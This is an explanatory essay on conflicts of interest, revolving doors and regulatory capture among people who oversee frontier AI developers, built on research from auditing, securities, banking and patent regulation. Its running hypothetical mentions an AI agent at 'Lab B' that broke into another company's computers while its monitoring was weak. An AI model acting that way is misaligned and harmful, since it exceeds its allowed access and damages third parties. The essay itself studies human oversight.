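# Conflicts of interest when technology firms or insiders oversee rival AI developers

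## What conflicts arise when insiders oversee rival AI developers?

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could sway a judgment that someone has a duty to make on other grounds, whether or not it does. Such conflicts are common in the oversight of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Overseers test models before release, check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and try to establish what went wrong after an incident. Few people can do this work, and many of them are insiders, meaning they work or recently worked for a developer, or have money, close relationships or job prospects at one. The organisations that know most about building such models are the developer's competitors.

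Rival developers can test one another's models, and a company can hire auditors. Non-profit evaluators and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models and safety practices. Inside the company, a board committee can review what management does. Developers also assess themselves, but *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties with self-assessment. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK institute, attributes much of outside evaluators' legitimacy to their independence. An outside overseer with its own conflicting ties risks losing that legitimacy.

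A hypothetical engineer left Lab A a year ago and still owns its shares. A government agency asks her to investigate Lab B, Lab A's closest competitor. Lab B had assured the public that it monitored its AI agents closely, but one of them broke into another company's computers. The agency wants to know whether Lab B's managers had known that the monitoring was weak.

### Why the conflict comes before any biased act

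The standard analysis of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson separated primary from secondary interests in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). A conflict is a set of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. For the engineer, it is an accurate account of what Lab B's managers knew.

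Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, counts as secondary interests not only money but also professional advancement, recognition, favours to friends and family, and help for students and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate, even desirable, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. Rules focus on money because officials can count and compare it, which makes it easier to regulate fairly. Thompson does not claim that money corrupts more than the other interests.

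On this account, the engineer has a conflict of interest before she opens any files, because the term describes her circumstances and the risk they carry. If she later slants a finding to protect her shares, that is a separate and worse problem, possibly misconduct or dishonesty.

People in the engineer's position often say they would never let money affect their work, and they may be right. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, by a committee of the US National Academies, explains why policies do not depend on establishing a person's motive. An investigation involves many small judgments, and a reviewer who went through all of them would probably still not know the motive. A serious attempt to find it would also intrude on the privacy of everyone concerned. The engineer cannot settle the question by examining her own motives either, because officials may deceive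 themselves about them, as Archon Fung and Dennis Thompson observe in work summarised in the Harvard Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*.

Most readers could not judge her report on its merits and ignore her shares, even if she asked them to, because they cannot see Lab B's records. Those who could check her work may get the chance only after the harm is done. Much of the evidence will also be ambiguous. Suppose a manager at Lab B once wrote that the monitoring "needs love". One honest investigator might take this as an admission that it was failing, while another might take it as ordinary office talk, and readers of the report would have to trust the investigator's judgment.

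A conflict of interest differs from a conflict of obligation, in which a person has two duties and cannot fulfill both. Suppose the engineer learned at Lab A, under a confidentiality agreement, of a cheap test that would have exposed Lab B's weakness. Her duty to keep the test confidential would then conflict with her duty to give the agency a full account. This conflict involves no private gain, and selling her shares would not resolve it.

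### Four ties, two directions

An overseer's private interests fall into four groups. The first is money, including shares, fees and anything else whose value depends on the outcome. The second is career prospects, including the next job, the next contract and professional reputation. The third is personal relationships, both friendly and hostile. The fourth, loyalty to a profession or a cause, is harder to classify because the cause may be a good one. An investigator who cares about AI safety has an admirable commitment, but her duty is to find out what happened, and the commitment becomes a secondary interest as soon as she is tempted to reach a different conclusion because it would help the cause.

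People usually worry that insiders will be lenient. Each tie can also make an overseer hostile, above all when the company under investigation competes with the one the overseer came from. For the engineer, the possibilities look like this:

| Tie | Towards leniency to Lab B | Towards hostility to Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Money: her shares in Lab A | A scandal could bring stricter rules for every developer and lower the value of Lab A too | Customers who leave Lab B may move to Lab A and raise the value of her shares |
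| Career prospects | Lab B is one of the few employers for her skills | She may want to return to Lab A, or to make her name with a damning report |
| Personal relationships | A friend from Lab A now works on Lab B's monitoring team | A manager she fell out with at Lab A now runs that team |
| Loyalty | She sympathises with fellow engineers who work to impossible deadlines | She believes that Lab A is careful and Lab B reckless |

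The agency can look up her shares and her past job, but it would learn about the friend, the old quarrel and her wish to work at Lab B only if she disclosed them. An agency that relied on the public record would therefore see mainly a reason for her to be too harsh, and could miss strong reasons for her to be too lenient. If she were investigating Lab A instead, her shares would favour leniency, while a bitter departure would favour harshness.

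There is little reason to expect opposite ties to cancel out, because they can affect different decisions. If a reviewer has friends on a developer's monitoring team and owns shares in a rival, the friendships may affect whom she interviews and how hard she presses, while the shares may affect how she words the conclusion. Her report could then spare the monitoring team and be unfair to the managers above it. No outsider can measure either effect well enough to subtract one from the other.

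The ties also affect how others judge her verdict. If she condemns Lab B, its lawyers will point to her shares. If she clears it, the finding ought to be more credible because it goes against her financial interest, but it will lose that credibility if people learn that she has applied for a job there. Even without the application, some readers will suspect her of overcompensating to look fair. Thompson describes the same suspicion in medicine, where an audience may discount a professor's criticism of industry as overcompensation for their industry ties.

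Thompson judges how serious a conflict is by how likely the secondary interest is to distort judgment and how much harm would follow. Distortion is more likely when the interest is large relative to the person's normal income, when the relationship is long or close, and when the person has wide discretion. Shares worth ten years of the engineer's salary create a more serious conflict than shares worth a week's. Her conflict is also more serious if she must decide whether managers misled the public than if she runs a fixed set of tests and records the scores. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether colleagues without ties of their own can review and correct her work.

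### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors face the same problem, and the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), holds them to a two-part standard. *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in 2001, requires auditors to be independent in fact, which means having an objective and unbiased state of mind. Because outsiders can rarely observe a state of mind, the rule also requires auditors to appear independent. An auditor fails this second test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC restated both requirements when it amended the rules in 2020.

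Independence in fact makes audits better, and independence in appearance lets investors rely on them. A person can have one without the other. The engineer may be fair and still fail the appearance test, because a reasonable person who knew about her shares would doubt her. A colleague with no shares but a secret grudge against Lab B's chief executive would lack independence in fact, yet would appear independent until the grudge became known.

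The Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents US auditors of public companies, lists four situations that count against an auditor's independence under the SEC's general standard: having a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, auditing one's own work, acting as the client's manager or employee, and acting as its advocate. These carry over to AI fairly well. If Lab B had copied monitoring software that the engineer wrote at Lab A, she would be auditing her own work. Her shares in Lab A are a less familiar problem, because auditing rules deal largely with ties between auditor and client, and she owns nothing in Lab B. The phrase "conflicting interest" is broad enough to cover a stake in the client's competitor, but an AI oversight body that only copied a list of forbidden ties to the client could miss it.

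Thompson objects to policies that tell professionals to avoid "even the appearance of a conflict of interest" because the phrase implies that an apparent conflict is milder than a real one. In his view, people who cannot see motives judge every conflict from outside. The phrase also invites accusations from anyone who finds something suspicious, however poorly informed. He disagrees with the SEC less than it may seem, since the SEC ties appearance to a reasonable investor who knows the facts, and Thompson wants charges of conflict to rest on objective rules, past experience and publicly available facts. By either standard, the engineer's shares count as a conflict, but a rumour that she once had lunch with Lab A's founder does not.

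### From one person's conflict to a captured regulator

A conflict of interest belongs to a particular person or organisation in a particular role, while regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

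Stigler starts from the fact that only the state can compel people. A rule that favours an industry can be worth a great deal to each firm in it, while each member of the public loses too little to study the matter or punish the politicians responsible. The firms tend to prevail because they can offer money, votes and jobs. They often prefer rules to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. Rules that control entry to the market or limit substitute products protect the firms already in it. One of his examples is Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

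A captured agency can be gentle with established firms and harsh with their challengers. Capture can work through shared identity, status and relationships, without bribes, shareholdings or the promise of a job. Scholars call this cultural capture. For example, if an agency always relied on former Lab A staff, its idea of normal practice would come from Lab A, and it might mistake Lab B's different methods for negligence.

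Stigler stated his thesis too strongly. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that within a few years the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, which fits poorly with the idea that regulation protects incumbents. Governments also imposed environmental rules that industries fought. Stigler assumed that private and public interests conflict, but one rule can serve both. If Lab A supports a strict safety standard or is satisfied with the engineer's report, that is a reason to look closely, but it doesn't prove that the agency has been serving Lab A.

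### Why overseers recruit insiders anyway

An agency that refused to appoint anyone with a tie to a developer would struggle to find people who could do the job. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), the vast majority of US AI security talent is outside government, with hundreds of safety and security researchers at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Lynne Parker, a former deputy US chief technology officer cited by Lawfare, warned that much higher wages draw many experts to private labs.

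Jobs at AI companies often come with shares, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that many experts on frontier AI own equity in the companies that build it. They warn that barring all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees of a private company may have no quick way to sell their shares, and even candidates who have never worked in the industry may own small stakes through index funds that include AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, likewise consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer.

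Rules that are too broad cause problems in other fields too. The Ash Center article describes an education economist who could not work on federal student loan policy because she had student debt, as tens of millions of Americans do. Fung and Thompson fear that such rules discredit reasonable ones and keep capable people out of public service.

Expertise is of limited use without access. Brundage and colleagues write that a company knows its own systems but lacks credibility when it vouches for them, while outsiders may be credible but often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who build and run safety systems have practical knowledge that may not be written down. An engineer who has built such systems at Lab A knows what to ask Lab B's staff and notices when an answer is incomplete.

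Outside evaluators' need for access also creates a conflict of interest, because developers mostly let them in by choice and may not invite back an evaluator they dislike. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Even an evaluator with no shares, no friends at the company and no wish to work there would have this reason to soften a report. A government agency with the legal power to demand Lab B's records would not, but it would still need someone who could understand the records.

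## Do investigators go easier on companies that might hire them?

The engineer might go easy on Lab B if she hopes for a better-paid job there. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) quotes the former US congressman Barney Frank, who thought that criticising a company and then hoping for a job there "goes against what we know about human nature". Economists who studied the careers of securities lawyers, bank regulators, patent examiners and credit analysts found leniency in some cases, but they also found that some of the people who left for industry had been tougher or more accurate than the colleagues who stayed.

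### Two ways to win an offer

According to the job-bid hypothesis, overseers treat a company leniently because they hope to work there. According to the display-of-skill hypothesis, companies hire overseers for their expertise, so overseers who want a job have a reason to work harder and show their skill, for instance by building a strong case. Economists usually call the first idea "rent seeking" or a "quid pro quo" and the second "human capital."

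Some invented figures show how the two compare. Suppose the engineer would earn $420,000 a year more in industry than at the agency, and that an average report would give her a 10% chance of an offer. If a lenient report raises that chance to 13%, leniency is worth three percentage points of $420,000, or $12,600 a year. If a tough, well-argued report raises it to 14%, toughness is worth $16,800. On these figures she does better by being tough, but if the two percentages changed places she would do better by being lenient. The pay gap determines how much is at stake, while the direction of the incentive depends on what employers reward. (The sums leave out the risk of getting caught and the value she places on her own honesty.)

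In a 2017 draft of the same study, Kempf put the display-of-skill hypothesis into a formal model of analysts at a credit rating agency. An analyst keeps adding effort, *e*, up to the point where

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU

The left side is the utility an investigator loses by working a little harder. On the right, p′(e) is how much that effort raises the chance of a job offer, and ΔEU is the lifetime gain from taking the job. As long as employers hire fewer than half of the candidates, a higher hiring rate strengthens the incentive, because more people are close enough to an offer for extra effort to decide whether they get one. The same reasoning would apply to extra leniency if employers rewarded that. Large pay gaps and frequent hiring should therefore give investigators a strong incentive either to work harder or to be more lenient, depending on which employers reward.

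### Lawyers, bank regulators and audit inspectors

The best-known evidence for the display-of-skill hypothesis comes from the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014; final version 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in an industry and jobs overseeing it, and 31% of these lawyers moved to private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

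SEC lawyers who left for law firms had enforcement records similar to their colleagues', except that they won higher damages in the cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile on that measure, rather than one in the middle of the range, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

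The employers in this study were law firms, and a defence firm has an obvious use for someone who knows how the SEC builds a hard case. An accused company might not value that knowledge in the same way. None of the lawyers joined a firm they had opposed in court, so the study could not test how a lawyer treats a particular firm she hopes to join. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. The SEC does not release data on the people and companies it investigated but did not charge, and a lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour could do it most quietly before charges were filed. deHaan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage. The SEC could hardly avoid bringing charges in those cases, so any favour would have to show in the penalties, and they found no sign of one.

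The study did find some hints of leniency. Among lawyers who left for specialist firms, those in the Washington office, who were closest to the SEC's leadership, brought fewer criminal cases. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged fewer chief executives, but the difference disappeared when the study compared early and late cases handled by the same lawyers. That comparison covered only 15 lawyers. Damages were also lower when the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers, which suggests that some of the influence comes after lawyers leave the SEC.

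The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has focused on this later influence. Its *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former SEC employees helping companies shape new rules, counter investigations and win exemptions from federal law. Most of this work would never appear in a court file. POGO's Michael Smallberg told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that he did not dispute the findings of deHaan and colleagues but doubted that a single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

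The evidence on bank regulators is similar but less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for a US banking regulator. They compared yearly job moves from 1988 onwards with the number of severe enforcement orders each regulator issued in each state. When enforcement was heavy, slightly more regulators left for industry, and many more people joined the regulators. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for industry at those times.

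Lucca and colleagues suggest that people join the regulator to learn new rules and leave when industry will pay for that knowledge, a pattern they call "regulatory schooling". An overseer who plans to sell her understanding of the rules has a reason to favour complicated ones, even if they make nobody safer.

They also describe their test as "naïve", with good reason. It counts departures without connecting any regulator's decisions to the bank that later employed her, so it would miss a regulator who spared one bank and then joined it. Banks under pressure also need more people who understand enforcement, regardless of how strict those people were as regulators. The result makes it less likely that regulators generally trade leniency for jobs, but it provides little evidence about individual deals.

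The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large audit firms hired more former PCAOB employees after reports that listed more deficiencies. Firms that hired more of them had fewer deficiencies later, though not in the year the new staff arrived. The delay is somewhat easier to explain by better auditing than by favours from former colleagues, which could have started at once. Firms with an unusually bad report might also have improved without these hires.

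An inspector who finds faults may therefore increase demand for people with her skills, but the firm may still hire a gentler colleague with the same knowledge. The study shows what firms do after a bad report, but not whether inspectors treated the firms that later hired them differently from other firms.

### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where researchers could connect individual decisions to employers. Examiners there decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018, revised 2024) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the firms those examiners joined.

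Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The patent office assigns applications within each specialised unit roughly at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from a favoured firm. The study also compared how the same examiner treated different firms and accounted for some firms doing better with every examiner, so generous examiners or unusually good law firms do not explain the result.

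Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways a more innocent explanation, that an examiner saw excellent applications from a firm, approved them, and came to think it would be a good place to work. They reasoned that an examiner does not know which firm will have a vacancy but often knows where she wants to live, and they found that examiners also granted more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. For the firms that hired the examiner, the difference in grant rates averaged about 7.4 percentage points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, when more firms were hiring.

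The last check used the locations of the examiners' universities. Examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and those who later left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near those places. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Admiration for a firm's work cannot easily explain this, since the examiners had chosen their universities before they read any applications.

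The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited the ones examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often. Citations are only a rough measure of quality, but if examiners had just been rewarding better inventions, these patents should have been cited more. Examiners also made future employers narrow their claims less. Examination added an average of about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner.

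Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding, or a reluctance to annoy someone who may soon do you a favour, would produce the same pattern in the data as a secret agreement. An examiner's job makes such favours easy. One examiner makes each decision, and busy supervisors approve most of them with little scrutiny. The cover sheet on each letter names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows who made the decision.

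Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have also favoured future employers, but by a smaller amount. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (*Revolving doors on Wall Street*, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts who moved to a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they left, but had not inflated those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, which they consider modest. The 2016 study covers only analysts who joined companies they had rated, so it provides little evidence about those who moved elsewhere.

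Kempf's study also covers those moves. It follows 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings they gave to securities backed by pools of loans between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, and Kempf used these corrections, which the analysts did not control, to measure each analyst's accuracy. Investment banks, which arranged and sold these securities, hired 27% of the analysts.

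The banks preferred accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average, or more accurate than roughly five in six colleagues, was 78% more likely to move to a prestigious bank. That is an increase of 5.5 percentage points, because few analysts moved in any one period. The result held when Kempf measured accuracy by the losses on the securities instead of by Moody's own corrections.

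Banks may simply have hired analysts who were already good. To separate talent from incentive, Kempf used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and departures to banks by analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of security. Both made a bank job more likely for reasons unrelated to the analyst's own ability. A rise of one standard deviation in the likelihood of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. Kempf's 2020 results are the best evidence that the prospect of a job can make overseers better at their work.

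However, the same data also show analysts bidding for jobs at particular banks. Optimism about a bank's deal raised an analyst's chance of an offer from that bank, though it did not improve the analyst's overall chance of a bank job. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, an earlier version of the study found that analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

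Kempf also measured accuracy relative to colleagues who rated similar products at the same time, so any leniency they all shared would cancel out. The agencies rated many of these securities far too highly before the financial crisis, so an analyst could be among the most accurate people in the office and still be much too generous.

### Why the results differ

Studies tend to find leniency when they look at how people treated the particular company that later hired them, but toughness or skill when they look at everyone who leaves for industry. In the 2017 draft, Kempf offered this difference in scope as an explanation for the mixed results, and it fits most of the evidence.

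| Study | Who hired the overseers | Conduct in general | Conduct towards the future employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms that defend companies | Tougher, if the firm specialised in SEC cases | Not tested: no lawyer joined a firm that they had opposed |
| Lucca and colleagues | Private companies, including banks | More departures when enforcement was heavy | Not measured |
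| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Law firms that file patents | More patents granted overall, with more citations | More patents granted, with fewer citations |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Companies that the analysts rated | No inflated ratings for other companies | Inflated ratings |
| Kempf | Investment banks | More accurate | Optimism raised the chance of an offer |

The same person can be rigorous with most companies and lenient with a future employer. Patents from examiners who later left for law firms received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, even though the ones they granted to future employers received far fewer. An overseer can earn a reputation for rigour by being strict with nine companies, then go slightly easier on a tenth that might hire her. Her average would still look excellent, and anyone could truthfully cite it to reassure the public.

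Some decisions are also easier to observe than others. Every defence firm can see when an SEC lawyer charges a chief executive, and later losses or corrections eventually expose an inaccurate credit rating. A decision to drop an inquiry, or to let a vague patent claim stand, is visible mainly to the company that benefits. Overseers probably show their skill in decisions that many employers can see and do favours in those that only one can see, although none of these studies compares the visible and hidden decisions of the same people.

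Comparing leavers with stayers is also tricky because leavers are often more able. Lucca and colleagues found that bank regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, when the typical stay was six years. If able people are both tougher and easier to employ, tougher investigators will get more job offers even if they aren't trying to impress employers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for each lawyer's likelihood of leaving and got the same results. They also argued that if ability fully explained the results, all the good lawyers who left should have been tougher, not only those who joined specialist firms. This argument weakens the ability explanation but doesn't rule it out, because ability may also affect which firms a lawyer can join.

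Selection can also hide leniency. An examiner who favours a firm in the hope of a job offer but never receives one is counted among those who stayed, so any study that compares leavers with stayers will understate the effect. The patent study's finding about nearby firms partly corrects for this, because it captures favours to employers who might have hired the examiner but did not. However, it covers only examiners who eventually left.

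The case for or against the revolving door varies by department, according to research presented in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), so the answer may differ between agencies. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined the work histories of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs and found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the past two years. The appointees may have brought influence or a better understanding of how to bid. If companies value the influence, they have a motive to reward overseers who stay friendly.

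The effects of a past employer are less settled. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee, who found subtle revolving-door effects at the SEC and suggest that a cooling-off period for newly hired regulators might help. deHaan and colleagues had found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not, but they studied a small sample of trial lawyers in accounting cases. The engineer's years at Lab A could matter even if she never wants to go back.

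### When there are few employers

None of these studies covers AI companies, so applying them to AI is an inference from other fields. The findings about particular employers are probably more relevant to AI than the findings about average toughness, because an AI investigator has so few potential employers. In Kempf's data, analysts were almost four times as likely to move to a bank whose products they were not rating as to one whose products they were, so a general reputation for accuracy was more useful to them than one bank's favor. But an engineer who can use her skills fully at only a handful of companies will often be investigating one of them.

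Continuing with the invented figures from before, suppose a harsh report on Lab B lowers her chance of an offer there by six percentage points and raises it by one point at each other company that might want her. With ten such companies, she gains four points overall, worth $16,800 a year if the chances add up. With only three, and the same reaction from each employer, she loses three points, or $12,600 a year.

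The pay gap between government and industry may also be much wider in AI than in patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that patent examiners typically earn between about $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while new patent attorneys can earn as much as $160,000. They found leniency with a gap of that size, and about twice as much in years of strong job growth. If AI companies are hiring fast at several times an agency's salary, investigators could have a much stronger incentive to go easy on them. Investigators could also have a stronger incentive to do excellent work, since a wide pay gap raises the value of whatever employers reward, and AI companies need people who can find flaws in their systems.

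Which of these is stronger may depend on the task. The prospect of a job is more likely to keep the engineer honest when she tests Lab B's monitoring than when she establishes what its managers knew, which is her actual assignment. If she finds a way around the monitoring, other companies can repeat the test and see how good she is, and even Lab B might want to hire her. But a gentle reading of an ambiguous message can look just as competent as a harsh one, and the people at Lab B will care far more than anyone else about which she chooses.

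Her next employer might also be a competitor of Lab B. Kempf cites a study by Lourie of stock analysts who went to work for a company they had covered. Before they moved, they became more optimistic about that company and more pessimistic about others. If the engineer hopes to return to Lab A, she could write a harsh report on Lab B to improve her chances of being hired.

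## Do friendship and professional loyalty change what investigators find?

An investigator who has no plans to change jobs may still go easy on people she likes, admires or regards as colleagues. If the engineer's friend from Lab A now works on Lab B's monitoring team, the engineer has a reason to interpret the evidence favorably even if she gains nothing by it. The clearest evidence that such ties matter comes from China, where company auditors raised fewer objections when they had attended the same university as the people they dealt with. Evidence from medicine and bank supervision is harder to interpret, because people also keep quiet out of fear, and because experts with the same training often agree for good reasons.

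### Three channels of cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak proposed that regulators are more likely to accept a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. He offered this theory of cultural capture to explain why US banking agencies generally sided with the banks in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Many people contested the agencies' policies at the time, so a lack of opposing arguments could not explain the pattern, and outright corruption did not seem to either.

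The first of these channels is identity. When experimenters divide people at random into meaningless groups, the members trust their own group more and give it more money. Trainee officers in the Swiss army behaved the same way towards their own platoons. Kwak gives an example from banking. In 2010, the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but turned out to work for another bank regulator, which probably had staff permanently stationed there.

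Status influences regulators through admiration. Bankers were rich and finance was glamorous. At the industry's peak, 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work took jobs in it. Famous economists also supported the industry. The old rules for how much capital banks should hold against losses treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Leading academics supported an alternative based on statistical models that some regulators could not follow. Kwak accepts that relying on expert endorsement can be sensible, but adopting the new theory also let regulators feel up to date.

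Relationships matter because people find it hard to harm someone they meet regularly. After meeting US Treasury officials in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had left with more sympathy for them: "I have been corrupted, a little." The ties were much older at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. An employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said that almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and that some had lifelong friends on them.

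Familiarity with a company can also lead an overseer to focus on its competitors. The same agency's offshore energy division chose to concentrate on small independent developers, partly because it knew the major companies better. An agency staffed by former Lab A engineers could likewise give Lab B most of its scrutiny, even if no one there wished Lab B harm.

Kwak's experimental evidence comes from laboratory games, students and supermarket cashiers, so it supports his psychological claims better than any claim about a particular banking rule. He thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. If he is right about how cultural capture works, though, it could last longer than bribery, because a bribed regulator would switch sides for a better offer, while one who has absorbed the industry's view believes it and may not know where it came from.

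### Auditors and their old classmates

China is a good place to study personal ties because individual auditors there must sign their reports, and their professional institute publishes where they studied. Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, counted an auditor as connected if they had attended the same university as one of the client's executives. Connected auditors were more likely to give favourable opinions, especially to companies in financial distress. Their clients relied more on accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment, and more often had to revise their earnings downwards later. These companies' share prices also reacted less to their reported earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures less.

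A second group of researchers looked at auditors' ties to the audit committee, the board members who supervise a company's accounts and its outside auditors. An early version of their study, *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?* (He, Pittman and colleagues), covered 6,998 annual observations of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2004 and 2010. In about 18% of them, at least one committee member had attended the same college as an auditor who signed the audit report.

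The main measure was how often auditors issued a "modified" opinion, meaning they qualified their approval, declined to give an opinion or added an explanatory warning. Fewer modified opinions could be a good sign, since an auditor who knows a company well may raise fewer false alarms. The researchers therefore checked whether the companies later had to correct their accounts or were punished by regulators for misreporting. If connected auditors had only avoided false alarms, their clients should have had no more corrections or punishments than other companies.

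| Outcome | Average frequency | Odds with a school tie, compared with no tie |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor issues a modified opinion | 7.6% | 0.67 times |
| Company later corrects its accounts | 11.4% | 1.36 times |
| Regulator later punishes misreporting | 2.5% | About 1.7 times |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these ratios are not quite the same as changes in probability. A school tie would lower an 8% chance of a modified opinion to about 5.5%, and raise an 11% chance of a company having to correct its accounts to about 14%. Connected auditors gave fewer warnings even though their clients' accounts needed correcting more often, which means they were missing real problems or letting them pass.

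Connected auditors also earned fees about 3% higher, or roughly 15,800 yuan on an average fee of 519,000. Xianjie He and colleagues doubt that anyone would risk losing a professional licence, or even going to prison, for so little. They think it more likely that a small favour made the auditor feel obliged and therefore more lenient, without any agreement. Donghui Wu, who worked on both studies, goes further about ties between auditors and executives, saying in CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* (guanxi is the Chinese term for personal connections) that the trust they create "facilitates collusion".

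Shared schooling is a crude measure of friendship, because two graduates of one university may have studied there decades apart and never met. The effect could come from a shared identity as much as from friendship. He and colleagues expected closer ties to do more harm, and they found clearer effects when, for example, the connected person chaired the committee. But they could not detect a difference in audit opinions when they compared chairs directly with ordinary members, so the evidence that closer ties do more harm is weak. The version published in 2017 added shared employers and ties between professors and students to the measure. *The Social Ties Factor on Audit Quality*, by Sieh and Huang, reports that the harm remained but was smaller at better-governed companies.

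Bad audits cannot have caused the ties, because people go to university long before they sign audit reports. A company that wanted a lenient auditor might still look for a connected one, but He and colleagues consider this unlikely because companies choose an audit firm and the firm assigns the individual auditors. They chose China partly because personal connections carry so much weight in business there, so the effects may be smaller in other countries.

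### When ties bring better information

Friendship can also help an audit. A committee member may warn an auditor who is an old classmate about a doubtful transaction, or support her when managers press her to drop an objection. In the Chinese data, the harm outweighed any such benefit, but that is not true everywhere. A Korean study by Kwon and Yi, cited by He and colleagues, linked social ties between auditors and chief executives to better accounting as well as higher fees.

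Christensen, Omer and colleagues found that audits improved when a former partner of the audit firm sat on the client's audit committee, and that these clients were less likely to dismiss the firm. The improvement may have come from the former partner's knowledge of auditing rather than the relationship with the firm.

In another study, researchers tried to separate the two kinds of tie. Cooley's *Clubby Ties Bind Audit Committee Members and Executives* reports that companies whose audit committee members were friends of the chief executive bought fewer audit services and manipulated their earnings more. Their auditors were also less likely to report weak internal controls. Ties that came from giving and seeking professional advice did no apparent harm. Schmidt's research on company takeovers, which He and colleagues summarise, fits these findings well. Boards with social ties to the chief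 executive did better when the company needed advice and worse when the chief executive needed to be restrained.

The engineer's friend could both help her and bias her. He might point her to a log she would never have found alone, which shows that the monitoring had failed for weeks. She might then leave out of her report that he had read the log and done nothing.

### Doctors who know about a dangerous colleague

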